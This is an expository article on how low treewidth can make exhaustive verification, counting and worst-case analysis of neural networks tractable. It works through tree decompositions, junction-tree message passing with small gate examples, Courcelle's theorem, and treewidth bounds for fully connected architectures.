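# Low treewidth and the exhaustive analysis of neural networks

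## What are exhaustive analysis and treewidth?

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and its treewidth is a number that measures how close it is to being a tree. Many problems that take exponential time on graphs in general take only linear time on graphs of small treewidth. A neural network is a graph whose points are neurons and whose lines are weighted connections. Small treewidth might therefore make it possible to analyse a network exhaustively, which means reaching a conclusion that holds for every input in a stated set, not only the inputs tested.

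A network with 50 binary inputs has 2^50 possible input settings, about 10^15, and a computer that tried a million per second would need about 36 years to try them all. But suppose the neurons form a chain. The first neuron reads inputs 1 and 2, and each later neuron reads the neuron before it and one new input, so 49 neurons use all 50 inputs. Each neuron outputs 1 when its new input is 1 and the value before it is 0, and 0 otherwise. Only one bit of information about the first 49 inputs reaches the last neuron. We can therefore go along the chain and work out, for each neuron, which of the four combinations of incoming bits can occur and what the neuron outputs for each. This takes 49 × 4 = 196 steps and covers all 10^15 settings. If we also keep tallies along the way, we find that exactly 375,299,968,947,541 settings, almost exactly a third, make the last neuron output 1.

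Nobody would train a network to do this, and the chain is easy to analyze only because so little information passes from one part to the next. We don't yet know whether trained networks have enough of the same property.

### A network as a graph

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) defines a feed-forward network as a directed acyclic graph, so values move from the inputs to the output without loops. Each neuron multiplies every value it receives by a weight, then adds the products and a constant called the bias to get a number z. It passes on max(0, z), a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. If z is positive, the neuron is active and passes on z unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and passes on 0. Each neuron in the chain is a ReLU with weight 1 on its new input, weight −1 on the value before it and no bias.

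Most neural networks are arranged in layers, each taking its input from the one before. Sälzer and Lange (2022) draw them as layered graphs in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, where a missing edge stands for a weight of zero. The *network graph* follows the same convention. Its vertices are the inputs and neurons, and its undirected edges are the nonzero weights. Weight sparsity, the share of weights that are exactly zero, therefore determines how many edges the graph has but not how they are arranged.

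### Three exhaustive questions

The most common exhaustive analysis is *verification*, which means deciding whether any input in a given region makes the network produce a forbidden output. A stricter question is how many such inputs there are. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the number of violating inputs divided by the number of inputs in the region. In its worked example, a tiny network has two inputs, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and 8,951 of the 10,201 input points violate the property, a rate of 87.7%. A yes-or-no verifier would return the same verdict for this network as for one that fails at a single point, so it can't show which is safer. A third question is which input is worst, for instance which one pushes the output furthest past a safety limit. An exact count or an exact maximum also settles whether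 a bad input exists, so neither can be much easier to compute than verification.

Testing on samples answers none of these with certainty. If only one of the 2^50 inputs is bad, a billion random tests have less than one chance in a million of hitting it. Even if all billion tests come back clean, there could still be about three million bad inputs, at the usual 95% confidence level. Samples estimate a violation rate well when violations are common, but the largest output in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum. An adversary also does not pick inputs at random. Earlier certification work tested ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that such testing cannot rule out faults in a neural network version of the system, because its inputs vary continuously.

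### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP (P = NP), which most researchers doubt is possible. The class coNP has certificates for "no" answers instead. The question "Is this network safe on every input?" is in coNP because a single unsafe input proves that the answer is "no". The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, where the task is to find how many certificates exist.

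Katz and colleagues stated that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The claim is right, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them. To show that the problem is in NP, the original proof used the bad input as the certificate, without showing that it can be written with polynomially many digits. The repaired proof instead uses a list of which ReLUs are active. Once the list is fixed, every neuron is a linear function of the input, so linear programming can find a bad input in polynomial time.

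The other half is to translate a known hard problem into a network. In 3-SAT, one must set true-or-false variables so that every clause of a formula holds, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 if at least one of three binary inputs is 1, and 0 if none is. A network can hold one such gadget per clause and add up the results. With binary inputs, the formula has a solution exactly when the sum can reach the number of clauses. But a network's inputs are real numbers, and fractions could reach that sum even when the formula has no solution. Katz and colleagues used a gadget meant to exclude fractions, but it let them through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which, for real x, is zero only at 0 and 1.

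Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer and one output are enough for this hardness, and that the weights and biases need only three values between them: one negative, one positive and zero. The other two exhaustive questions are also hard. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting is #P-complete, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even approximating the maximum output within any constant factor is NP-hard.

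Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some networks, but a particular network may still be as easy to analyze as the chain. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each, so a naive search would have to check 2^300 patterns of active and inactive neurons. For 42 of the networks, Reluplex proved in under eight hours altogether that a certain head-on situation never produces the advice "clear of conflict". It ran out of time on another property, which was tested on a single network. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list benchmarks that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, with properties that range from changes to one pixel to changes to all 150,528 input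 values, but they still describe verification as an open problem.

Soltanalian shows that, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every starting network, even after random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 is added to every weight and bias. Under that assumption, worst-case hardness does not depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which a little noise would destroy. The theorem does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. A guarantee of easy analysis therefore has to come from something other than noise, and the pattern of connections, which noise leaves unchanged, is an obvious candidate.

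### Tree decompositions

A *tree decomposition* of a graph is a tree whose nodes are sets of the graph's vertices. These sets are the *bags*, and they must meet three conditions:

- every vertex is in at least one bag;
- the two ends of every edge are together in at least one bag;
- the bags that contain any one vertex form a connected piece of the tree.

The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the *treewidth* k of the graph is the smallest width among its decompositions. We subtract one so that trees have treewidth 1.

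A small example is a graph with a ring of five vertices, a, b, c, d and e, and a sixth vertex f joined to c. Its tree can have the bag {a, c, d} in the middle, with {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {c, f} attached to it. Each of the six edges lies inside some bag, and the bags containing any given vertex, such as c, form a connected part of the tree. The largest bag has three members, so the width is 2. The vertices that two neighbouring bags share form a *separator*, a set whose removal cuts the graph into parts. For example, {a, b, c} and {a, c, d} share a and c, and once those two vertices are removed, no path connects b to d or e. Small treewidth means that the whole graph can be taken apart by removing small separators.

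*Pathwidth* is the same measure when the tree must be a path. It is never smaller than treewidth and exceeds it by at most a logarithmic factor. A hub with three arms of two edges each has treewidth 1 because it is a tree, but its pathwidth is 2.

Proving that a graph has large treewidth requires ruling out every decomposition of smaller width. This can often be done using the fact that a graph of treewidth k has a vertex with at most k neighbours. To see why, discard every bag that lies inside a neighbouring bag. A bag at the tip of the tree then holds a vertex that occurs in no other bag, so all of that vertex's neighbours must be in the same bag, which has at most k + 1 vertices. In a cycle every vertex has two neighbours, so the treewidth is at least 2, and three-vertex bags like those above achieve it. A complete graph on n vertices, where every two are joined, has treewidth n − 1. Two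 fully connected layers of n neurons each form a complete bipartite graph, where every vertex on one side is joined to every vertex on the other. Its treewidth is n, achieved by bags that each contain the whole left side and one vertex from the right.

The n by n grid has treewidth n as well, although its corners have only two neighbours. The proof of the lower bound uses a *bramble*, a family of connected vertex sets in which every two sets overlap or are joined by an edge. If it takes h vertices to hit every set in the family, the treewidth is at least h − 1. The grid's bramble consists of the bottom row, the rest of the right-hand column, and every cross made of one full row and one full column of the remaining smaller grid. It takes n − 1 vertices to hit all the crosses and one more each for the bottom row and the right-hand column, so h is n + 1 and the treewidth is at least n. *Treewidth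 is a lower bound on graph gonality* (2014) also uses a bramble for complete bipartite graphs, and notes that a connected graph with one or two edges more than a tree has treewidth 2.

How much these differences matter depends on how many ways there are to assign values to the vertices of one bag. If each vertex holds one bit, a bag of k + 1 vertices has 2^(k+1) possible assignments.

| Graph on 100 vertices | Treewidth | Settings of the largest bag |
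|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 | 4 |
| Cycle | 2 | 8 |
| 10 by 10 grid | 10 | 2,048 |
| Complete bipartite, 50 on each side | 50 | about 2 × 10^15 |
| Complete | 99 | about 10^30 |

A sparse graph can still have high treewidth. A square grid of a million vertices has fewer than two edges per vertex but a treewidth of 1,000. *Expanders* are sparse graphs that can't be split into large parts by removing only a few vertices, and their treewidth grows even faster, in proportion to the number of vertices.

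Treewidth also differs from *layer width*, the number of neurons in the largest hidden layer. One can redraw the 50-input chain in strict layers by adding neurons that copy each input forward until the chain uses it. The first hidden layer then has 49 neurons, but the network graph is still a tree.

### Fixed-parameter tractability

A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input size n, where f may grow very fast but doesn't depend on n. The weaker class XP allows running times such as n^k. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, 2^k × n is about a million steps, while n^k is 10^30.

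Whether verification is fixed-parameter tractable depends on the parameter. It is tractable in the number of ReLUs, since one can try every pattern of active and inactive neurons, but that number is large in any useful network. It is not tractable in the number of inputs d, under standard assumptions. Froese and colleagues showed that d must then remain in the exponent of the network's size, so brute-force enumeration is close to the best possible. An easier problem, deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever sends two inputs to the same output, is fixed-parameter tractable in d. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) gives an algorithm for it that runs in time (d + 1)^d times a polynomial.

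Treewidth is the classic parameter of this kind for problems on graphs. An algorithm that runs in linear time when treewidth is bounded can still be too slow to use in practice. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) gives a linear-time result for a problem that arises in training, on network architectures of bounded treewidth, but f, the factor in the running time that depends on treewidth, grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

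### Two graphs for one network

The relevant treewidth for exhaustive analysis is that of the *constraint graph*, not the network graph. The constraint graph joins every two variables that occur in the same constraint. A neuron and all its inputs form a clique in this graph, because an algorithm needs all the input values at the same time to check that the neuron's value is correct. *Principled Deep Neural Network Training through Linear Programming* (2018) restates the folklore lemma that every clique lies inside some bag. So for a single neuron with 1,000 inputs, the network graph is a star with treewidth 1, but the constraint graph has treewidth 1,000.

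The gap is small when neurons have few inputs. If the network graph has treewidth k and no neuron has more than m inputs, adding each neuron's inputs to every bag that contains it gives a decomposition of the constraint graph with bags of at most (k + 1)(m + 1) vertices. In the 50-input chain, the constraint graph is a row of triangles with treewidth 2. If a neuron has many inputs, splitting its sum into a chain of partial sums reduces the cliques to three vertices, but a partial sum usually takes more bits to represent than the values that went into it.

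### When the answer can be yes

The size of the computation also depends on b, the number of bits needed to write down the value of one neuron exactly. The standard method, a dynamic programme that passes tables between neighbouring bags, needs a table of up to about 2^(b(k+1)) rows for each bag. With k = 2 and b = 1 that is 8 rows. With 8 bits per value it is about 17 million, and with 32 bits about 8 × 10^28. A computer can hold a table of 2^30 rows but not one of 2^60, so b(k + 1) can be at most around 30 or 40. The method is therefore best suited to *quantised networks*, whose weights and neuron values come from a small finite set, and especially to binary networks, where b is 1. For real-valued networks, small treewidth does not guarantee that analysis is tractable. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even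 for networks only four neurons wide, whose constraint graphs have treewidth at most 7.

The analysis also requires finding a decomposition. Deciding whether a graph has treewidth at most k is NP-complete when k is part of the input. For any fixed k, an exact algorithm runs in time linear in the number of vertices but exponential in k³. A faster method, exponential only in k, either returns a decomposition of width at most 2k + 1 or establishes that the treewidth is more than k. Because the number of rows in the table grows exponentially with the width, going from k to 2k + 1 squares that number.

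## How does a tree decomposition let an algorithm cover every input?

The *junction tree algorithm* is the standard way to turn a tree decomposition into an exhaustive analysis. It never runs the network on a whole input. Instead it fills one small table for each bag and passes summaries between neighbouring bags until one table holds the answer. For a network whose values come from a finite set, there are five steps:

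1. Build the constraint graph. Every input and every neuron is a variable, and every neuron contributes one constraint: its value must be the one that its inputs produce.
2. Find a tree decomposition of this graph and pick one bag as the root.
3. Fill a table for each bag, with one row for every combination of values of its variables. Give each constraint to one bag that contains all its variables, and cross out the rows that break it.
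4. Pass messages towards the root, starting from the bags at the tips of the tree. A message is a smaller table over the variables that two neighbouring bags share. For each setting of those variables, it records what can happen in the part of the tree behind the sender.
5. Read off the answer at the root.

Step 3 is always possible because every clique of the constraint graph lies inside some bag.

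### Five inputs and four gates

A threshold neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With two binary inputs and weights of 1, a threshold of 1 makes it an OR gate and a threshold of 2 makes it an AND gate. Take a network of four such neurons:

- h₁ = x₁ OR x₂
- h₂ = h₁ AND x₃
- h₃ = h₂ OR x₄
- y = h₃ AND x₅

The task is to count how many of the 32 input settings make y equal to 1. The network graph is a tree with nine vertices and eight edges, so its treewidth is 1. The constraint graph also joins the two inputs of each gate, forming a row of four triangles, each sharing one vertex with the next. Its treewidth is 2. The triangles can serve as the bags, with {h₃, x₅, y} as the root.

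Each bag has three binary variables, so its table has eight rows. Only four are possible, because the gate's two inputs determine its output. Each possible row gets a count of the ways to set the inputs so far that produce it. To form the message, we add up the counts of the rows for each value of the shared variable.

| Bag | Surviving rows and their counts | Total for value 0 | Total for value 1 |
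|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, h₁ | 000: 1, 011: 1, 101: 1, 111: 1 | h₁: 1 | h₁: 3 |
| h₁, x₃, h₂ | 000: 1, 010: 1, 100: 3, 111: 3 | h₂: 5 | h₂: 3 |
| h₂, x₄, h₃ | 000: 5, 011: 5, 101: 3, 111: 3 | h₃: 5 | h₃: 11 |
| h₃, x₅, y | 000: 5, 010: 5, 100: 11, 111: 11 | y: 21 | y: 11 |

h₁ is 1 for 3 of the 4 settings of its inputs, h₂ for 3 of 8, h₃ for 11 of 16, and y for 11 of 32. At the second bag, the algorithm doesn't need to track which of the three settings of x₁ and x₂ made h₁ equal to 1, since nothing later depends on it.

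In algebraic terms, let G₁ to G₄ be functions that equal 1 when a row satisfies the gate and 0 when it does not. The count is the sum of G₁G₂G₃G₄ over all values of the variables, with y fixed at 1. Only G₁ contains x₁ and x₂, so the distributive law lets us move their sum inside:

Σ G₄(h₃, x₅, 1) · Σ G₃(h₂, x₄, h₃) · Σ G₂(h₁, x₃, h₂) · Σ G₁(x₁, x₂, h₁)

From left to right, the sums are over h₃ and x₅, over h₂ and x₄, over h₁ and x₃, and over x₁ and x₂. The innermost sum is the first message, and each sum further out is the next message.

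A second round of messages, from the root back to the tips, gives the same kind of count for every other variable. For example, we can count how many of the 11 settings with y = 1 also have x₁ = 1. The root keeps only its row with y = 1, where h₃ and x₅ are both 1, so its message is 0 for h₃ = 0 and 1 for h₃ = 1. The third bag then sends 1 for h₂ = 0 and 2 for h₂ = 1, and the second sends 2 for h₁ = 0 and 3 for h₁ = 1. The four rows in the first bag now have counts 2, 3, 3 and 3, which add up to 11. The two rows with x₁ = 1 contribute 6 of the 11. Two passes over the tree show how often each neuron is on when the output is 1, without a separate computation for each neuron.

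### Branches and shared inputs

The four bags form a path, but a tree may also branch. *New Perspectives on Semiring Applications to Dynamic Programming* (Baril, Couceiro and Lagerkvist, 2025) describes the general case with a decomposition in which neighbouring bags differ by at most one variable. The algorithm then needs only three operations. To *introduce* a variable, it extends every row with each possible value of that variable and removes the rows that break a constraint. To *forget* a variable, it merges the rows that differ only in that variable. To *join* two branches whose bags contain the same variables, it combines their tables row by row. Finally, it forgets all the remaining variables, which leaves a single entry.

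The join is correct because the shared bag is a separator. No constraint links a variable found only in one branch to a variable found only in the other, so once a row fixes the values in the bag, any valid completion on one side can be combined with any valid completion on the other. To count solutions, the algorithm multiplies the number of completions on each side. Both branches contain the variables in the shared bag, so Baril and colleagues assign each variable to just one place in the tree where it enters the solution, which prevents the two sides from describing it twice.

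Suppose two copies of the five-input network, with outputs y and y′, feed into an OR gate z. If the copies have separate inputs, z is 0 only when both outputs are 0, which happens for 21 × 21 = 441 of the 1,024 settings, so z is 1 for the other 583, or 57%. If the copies share the input x₅, the outputs are no longer independent, and multiplying the counts for y and y′ would give a wrong answer. Adding one bag, {x₅, y, y′}, where the two branches meet fixes this. In its rows with x₅ = 0, both outputs are 0 and the count is 16 × 16 = 256. With x₅ = 1, the counts are 25 for both outputs at 0, 55 for each of the two mixed cases, and 121 for both at 1. The counts add up to 512, the number of settings of nine inputs, and z is 1 for 55 + 55 + 121 = 231 of them, or 45%.

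The shared input creates a loop in the network graph, but the largest bag still has three variables. A loop causes no difficulty as long as the bags along it can include the shared variable and stay small. When the treewidth is large, hundreds of such variables must share a bag, and the analysis becomes difficult.

### Deciding, counting and optimising

The five steps also work when the entries are not counts. The algorithm uses one operation to merge rows and another to combine parts. It works for any pair of operations in which the second distributes over the first, as multiplication does over addition. Such a pair, with suitable zero and one elements, is a *semiring*. With "or" and "and", the entries are true or false and the answer is whether a solution exists. With sum and product, the answer is the number of solutions. With max and plus, it is the best score.

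For the third case, suppose all five inputs start at 0 and an adversary wants to make y equal 1 by changing as few of them as possible. Each input set to 1 scores −1, and a row's score is the sum of the input scores that contribute to it. The next table gives the results for the five-input network under all three pairs of operations. Each cell shows the entry for value 0 and then the entry for value 1.

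| Question | Operations | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it happen? | or, and | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| In how many ways? | sum, product | 1, 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 11 | 21, 11 |
| What is the best score? | max, plus | 0, −1 | 0, −2 | 0, −1 | 0, −2 |

The adversary needs two changes. If the algorithm also records which row achieved each maximum, it can trace the solution back from the root. It finds that x₅ and h₃ are 1, that h₃ is 1 because x₄ is 1, and that the other inputs stay at 0. This is the worst-case input, and the tables prove that no input with fewer changes has the same effect.

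To verify a claim over a smaller region, we only need to delete more rows. Suppose we want to prove that y is never 1 when x₃ and x₄ are both 0. We delete the rows with x₃ = 1 from the second bag and those with x₄ = 1 from the third. Then h₂ must be 0, so h₃ must be 0, and every remaining row at the root has y = 0. This proves the claim for all eight inputs in the region.

Baril and colleagues also combine two semirings into one, so that a single run finds the best score and counts the solutions that achieve it. In the example, the entry for y = 1 becomes a score of −2 and a count of 1, so the adversary has exactly one way to succeed with two changes. Unlike the other two tasks, counting requires that no partial solution be considered twice, because a repeat inflates a sum but doesn't change the result of an "or" or a max. The forget step meets this requirement because the rows it merges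 give the forgotten variable different values, so they can't describe the same solution.

*The Sum-Product Theorem* (2016) applies the same principle to Boolean formulas, where changing the semiring turns satisfiability into counting or into maximising the number of satisfied clauses. A related approach compiles the whole problem into a tractable Boolean circuit that can be reused for many queries.

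### The cost

Each table has up to 2^(b(k+1)) rows, and a graph with n vertices always has an optimal decomposition with at most n bags, so the total work is about

n × 2^(b(k+1)),

apart from a polynomial factor for handling the entries. This agrees with the bound that Baril and colleagues prove for constraint problems over a fixed finite domain, given a decomposition. Proofs based on standard hardness assumptions indicate that no general method does much better.

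With 50 inputs, the alternating pattern of OR and AND gates has 49 gates, each with a table of 8 rows, for a total of 392 rows. Half of those rows list the wrong output for their gate, which leaves 196, as in the chain of ReLUs. The last gate is an OR, and its output is 1 for exactly 750,599,937,895,083 of the 2^50 input settings. Adding another input doubles the number of settings but adds only eight rows.

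The same shape of network with 8-bit values needs 49 tables of 2^24 rows each, about 820 million rows in total, which is a modest job for one computer. Two 8-bit inputs determine the neuron's output, so only 65,536 rows in each table can satisfy the constraint, and the algorithm can generate only those rows. But the saving is at most a factor of 2^b for a single neuron's output, and an increase in k soon outweighs it.

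The property under analysis adds constraints, which can raise the treewidth, so how the property is stated affects whether the method can check it. A requirement that one output exceed another puts both outputs in the same constraint, and so in the same bag. A limit on the total number of changed inputs is worse when written as a single constraint, because it turns all the inputs into one clique. But a total can often be written as a score instead, as in the adversary example, where each input contributed its own −1 and the constraint graph stayed the same.

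Neurons with many inputs are a more serious obstacle. *Tractability via Low Dimensionality* (Ganian, Sommer and Sorge, 2026) applies dynamic programming on tree decompositions to the training of quantised ReLU networks, where the task is to choose the weights. The number of nonzero weights into a hidden neuron may grow with the size of the network, and standard dynamic programming can't search such solutions efficiently. The paper proves that if any solution exists, there is one in which the number of nonzero weights into each neuron is bounded in terms of the treewidth and the numbers of network inputs and outputs. Training is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in these three quantities. An analyst can't use this result on a finished network, whose weights are already fixed, because replacing it with a sparser network that fits the same data would leave the original unanalysed.

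### Where the method came from

The best-known form of the algorithm is for probabilistic inference. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988) developed it in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures* for expert systems, programs that reasoned about matters such as medical diagnosis. These systems represented knowledge as a network of causes and effects, with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The method first joins each variable's direct causes to one another, as the constraint graph joins the inputs of a neuron. A deterministic neuron is the special case in which every probability in the table is 0 or 1. If each of the five inputs in the example is a fair coin toss, the same messages give a probability of 11/32 that y is 1.

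In *Probability Propagation*, Shafer and Shenoy (1990) define a local computation as one that involves only a few variables that are close together in the graph. They credit several earlier algorithms, including one by Cannings, Thompson and Skolnick and one by Judea Pearl.

Kelly pointed out a limit of this approach in *Discussion of the Paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter*, printed alongside the 1988 article. The computation is feasible only if the cliques of the filled-in graph, which correspond to the bags, are not too large, and Kelly asked what happens when they are. One option, suggested by Pearl, was to fix the values of a few variables that break the long cycles, run the algorithm once for each setting of them, and combine the results. This is still exact, but the number of runs doubles with every binary variable fixed. Kelly also suggested random simulation and passing messages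 repeatedly around the cycles. Both give approximate answers, which may be enough for a diagnosis but cannot be used to prove a claim about every input.

Research on constraint satisfaction led to the same structure. Solving a constraint satisfaction problem means giving each variable a value from a finite set so that the combination meets every constraint. Rina Dechter and Judea Pearl's tree-clustering method groups the variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree, solves each cluster separately, and then makes the solutions of neighbouring clusters consistent. Eugene Freuder showed that problems whose constraint graphs have treewidth k can be solved in time proportional to n × d^(k+1), where d is the number of values per variable. Setting d = 2^b gives the formula above. A quantised network with a region and a forbidden output is a constraint satisfaction problem, so these results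 apply to it without change.

### Courcelle's theorem

In 1990, Bruno Courcelle proved a much more general result about graph properties that can be written in monadic second-order logic. Formulas in this formal language can use "some" and "every" for sets of vertices as well as for single vertices. For example, a formula can express that a graph has a colouring with three colours: there are three sets that together contain every vertex, and no edge has both ends in the same set. Courcelle's theorem states that any property expressible in this language can be checked in time f(φ, k) × n on graphs of treewidth k, where φ is the formula, so nobody has to design a new algorithm for each property.

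The theorem covers verification of a network of binary gates. The formula is true if there is a set of vertices, the ones with value 1, that agrees with every gate and contains the forbidden output. The theorem also covers questions that the five steps above don't handle directly. For example, when an operator controls some of the inputs and sensors supply the rest, we can ask whether there is a setting of the controls that avoids a forbidden output for every sensor reading. This question has a "there is" followed by a "for every", and an algorithm can also answer it in linear time when the gates have few inputs and the treewidth is bounded.

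The difficulty is the function f, which contains a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height grows with the number of times the formula switches between "some" and "every". A tower of three 2s with a 3 on top is already 2^256, or about 10^77. *Fine-Grained Bounds for Courcelle's Theorem* (Lokshtanov, Panolan and colleagues, 2026) recounts a proof by Frick and Grohe that such towers are unavoidable even when the graph is a tree and the formula has no set variables. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, under which 3-SAT takes exponential time.

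Lokshtanov and colleagues give nearly matching upper and lower bounds on how the running time depends on the structure of the formula. For a fixed formula with d alternating blocks of "some" and "every", the running time grows with the treewidth as a tower of exponentials of height d − 1. With one block, it is polynomial in the treewidth. With two blocks, which are enough for three-colouring, it is a single exponential, and each further block adds another level to the tower. The operator's question therefore takes much longer to answer than plain verification, though both take linear time in theory. Their algorithm can also count the solutions of a formula and find the one of least or greatest weight.

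*Courcelle's Theorem in Truly Linear FPT* (Korhonen, Lokshtanov and Saurabh, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes time proportional to the size of the graph plus a function of φ and k, where earlier algorithms multiplied the two. It cuts the graph into small pieces, solves every possible small piece once in advance, and then looks up the answers. The added function still contains the tower, so it is far too large to compute in practice. According to the paper, it also isn't clear how to extend the method to weighted problems, where all the pieces may be different. A network with arbitrary real weights would face the same problem.

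Courcelle's theorem is most useful for showing that an efficient algorithm exists. To analyse a network, one would write a dynamic programme for the specific question. The work per bag is then known to be 2^(b(k+1)).

### Finding a decomposition

Most practical methods build a decomposition by removing the vertices one at a time. Before removing a vertex, they join all its remaining neighbours to one another, and the vertex and those neighbours become a bag. *SAT-Driven Exact Treewidth via Safe Separators and Structure-Aware Encodings* (Krone, 2026) explains how to link these bags into a valid tree. The width is the largest number of neighbours any vertex has when it is removed, and the treewidth is the smallest width over all removal orders. Removing a vertex corresponds to summing out its variable, and the new edges connect the variables in the resulting table.

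The order of removal greatly affects how large the bags get. In the five-input example, removing x₁ first creates a bag of three, since its only neighbours are x₂ and h₁. Removing x₂, x₃ and so on along the chain creates no larger bag. Removing h₁ first is worse because it has four neighbours, x₁, x₂, x₃ and h₂, so the bag has five variables and 32 rows. Removing h₂ and h₃ next leads to a bag of seven. In the 50-input version, removing all the hidden neurons first, from left to right, ends with a bag of 52 variables. Its table would have 2^52 rows, four times as many as there are input settings, while a good order solves the same problem with 392 rows.

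Simple rules usually avoid such mistakes. The *min-degree* rule always removes a vertex with the fewest remaining neighbours, and the *min-fill* rule removes one whose removal adds the fewest new edges. On the example, min-fill finds an optimal order because some vertex can always be removed without adding edges. Both rules run quickly on large graphs, but neither has a useful guarantee in general. The width they return is an upper bound on the treewidth, which may be much lower.

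Finding the exact treewidth k of a graph with n vertices is NP-hard. Korhonen's *A Single-Exponential Time 2-Approximation Algorithm for Treewidth* (2021) credits Bodlaender with the exact algorithm whose running time is linear in n but exponential in k³. *An Improved Parameterized Algorithm for Treewidth* (2022) lowers the exponent below k³, but the running time then grows faster with n. According to *Fast and Practical Single-Exponential Algorithms for Branchwidth* (2026), the best bound without any assumption about k is about 1.7347^n. That is about 10^24 steps for a graph of 100 vertices, although a solver by Hisao Tamaki handles graphs of moderate size in practice.

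Krone instead translates the question "is the treewidth at most w?" into a Boolean formula for a SAT solver, a program that searches for satisfying assignments. The solver then tries different values of w. Splitting the graph first at separators that provably don't affect the answer speeds up the search on graphs that have them. But the formula contains a rule for every ordered triple of vertices, to keep the removal order consistent. A graph of 1,000 vertices would need about a billion of these rules, so the encoding can't be used on a large network unless its graph first splits into small pieces.

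Korhonen's own algorithm is the faster one, which finds a decomposition of width at most 2k + 1 in time 2^(O(k)) × n. It starts from a rough decomposition and repeatedly splits the largest bag. If the graph has treewidth at most k and the bag has at least 2k + 3 vertices, then some set of at most k + 1 vertices separates the graph into parts that each contain at most half of the bag. The algorithm groups the parts into three, makes a copy of the decomposition for each group, and connects the copies through a new bag that contains the separator. In each copy, the piece of the old bag has at most half the old vertices plus k + 1 from the separator, so it is smaller than the old bag. The algorithm stops when no bag has more than 2k + 2 vertices. If it can't split a larger bag, the treewidth must be more than k.

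The constant hidden in 2^(O(k)) is large. Belbasi and Kumar (2024), in *Optimized 2-Approximation of Treewidth*, put the growth of Korhonen's bound at 1782^k and reduce it to 81^k by merging redundant copies. At k = 10, 81^k is still about 10^19. Actual runs may be much faster than these worst-case bounds, but the bounds don't guarantee that the method is usable at that width. The extra width also enlarges the tables built later. With binary values and k = 14, the largest table can grow from 32,768 rows to about a billion. Korhonen and colleagues' truly linear method finds a decomposition even faster, but its width can be 2^(O(k)) times the optimum, which would make the tables doubly exponential in k.

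For a large network, it is therefore realistic to run min-fill or a similar rule and check the width of the resulting decomposition. If the width is 15 and the network is binary, the tables are small even if the decomposition is not optimal. If the width is 500, a better order might exist, and ruling that out requires a lower bound on the treewidth. One way to get a lower bound is to find a *minor*, a graph obtained from the original by deleting vertices or edges or by merging the two ends of an edge. These operations never increase the treewidth, so the original graph's treewidth is at least that of the minor. For example, if the constraint graph of a network contains a 100 by 100 grid as a minor, every decomposition has a bag of at least 101 variables, and its table would have at least 2^101 rows even with one bit per value.

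## How large is the treewidth of standard architectures?

Most neural networks are connected in one of a few regular patterns, whose treewidth we can bound by hand. Unless stated otherwise, the bounds below assume that every weight the architecture allows is nonzero. Pruning sets many of a network's weights to zero, which may lower its treewidth but can't raise it.

### Fully connected networks

Suppose that every hidden layer has w neurons and that each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Two adjacent hidden layers form a complete bipartite graph, so the treewidth is at least w. For the upper bound, Ganian and colleagues use one bag for each pair of adjacent hidden layers. They add a bag for each input, containing that input and the first hidden layer, and a bag for each output, containing that output and the last hidden layer. No bag has more than 2w vertices, so the treewidth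 is at most 2w − 1, regardless of the network's depth. Skip connections, which add a layer's values back in one layer later, raise this bound only to 2w, because old values can be replaced with new ones one at a time across successive bags.

With four or more such layers in a row, the treewidth is exactly 2w − 1. Each neuron in the first layer is joined to the whole second layer, so pairing each first-layer neuron with one in the second and merging each pair gives w vertices that are all joined to one another. Doing the same with the third and fourth layers gives a complete graph on 2w vertices, which is a minor of the network graph. In their introduction, Ganian and colleagues state that treewidth never exceeds the layer width, but this example shows that the factor of two in their formal bound is necessary. The ACAS Xu networks have six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so their treewidth is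 99, and the largest table would have 2^100 rows even with one bit per value.

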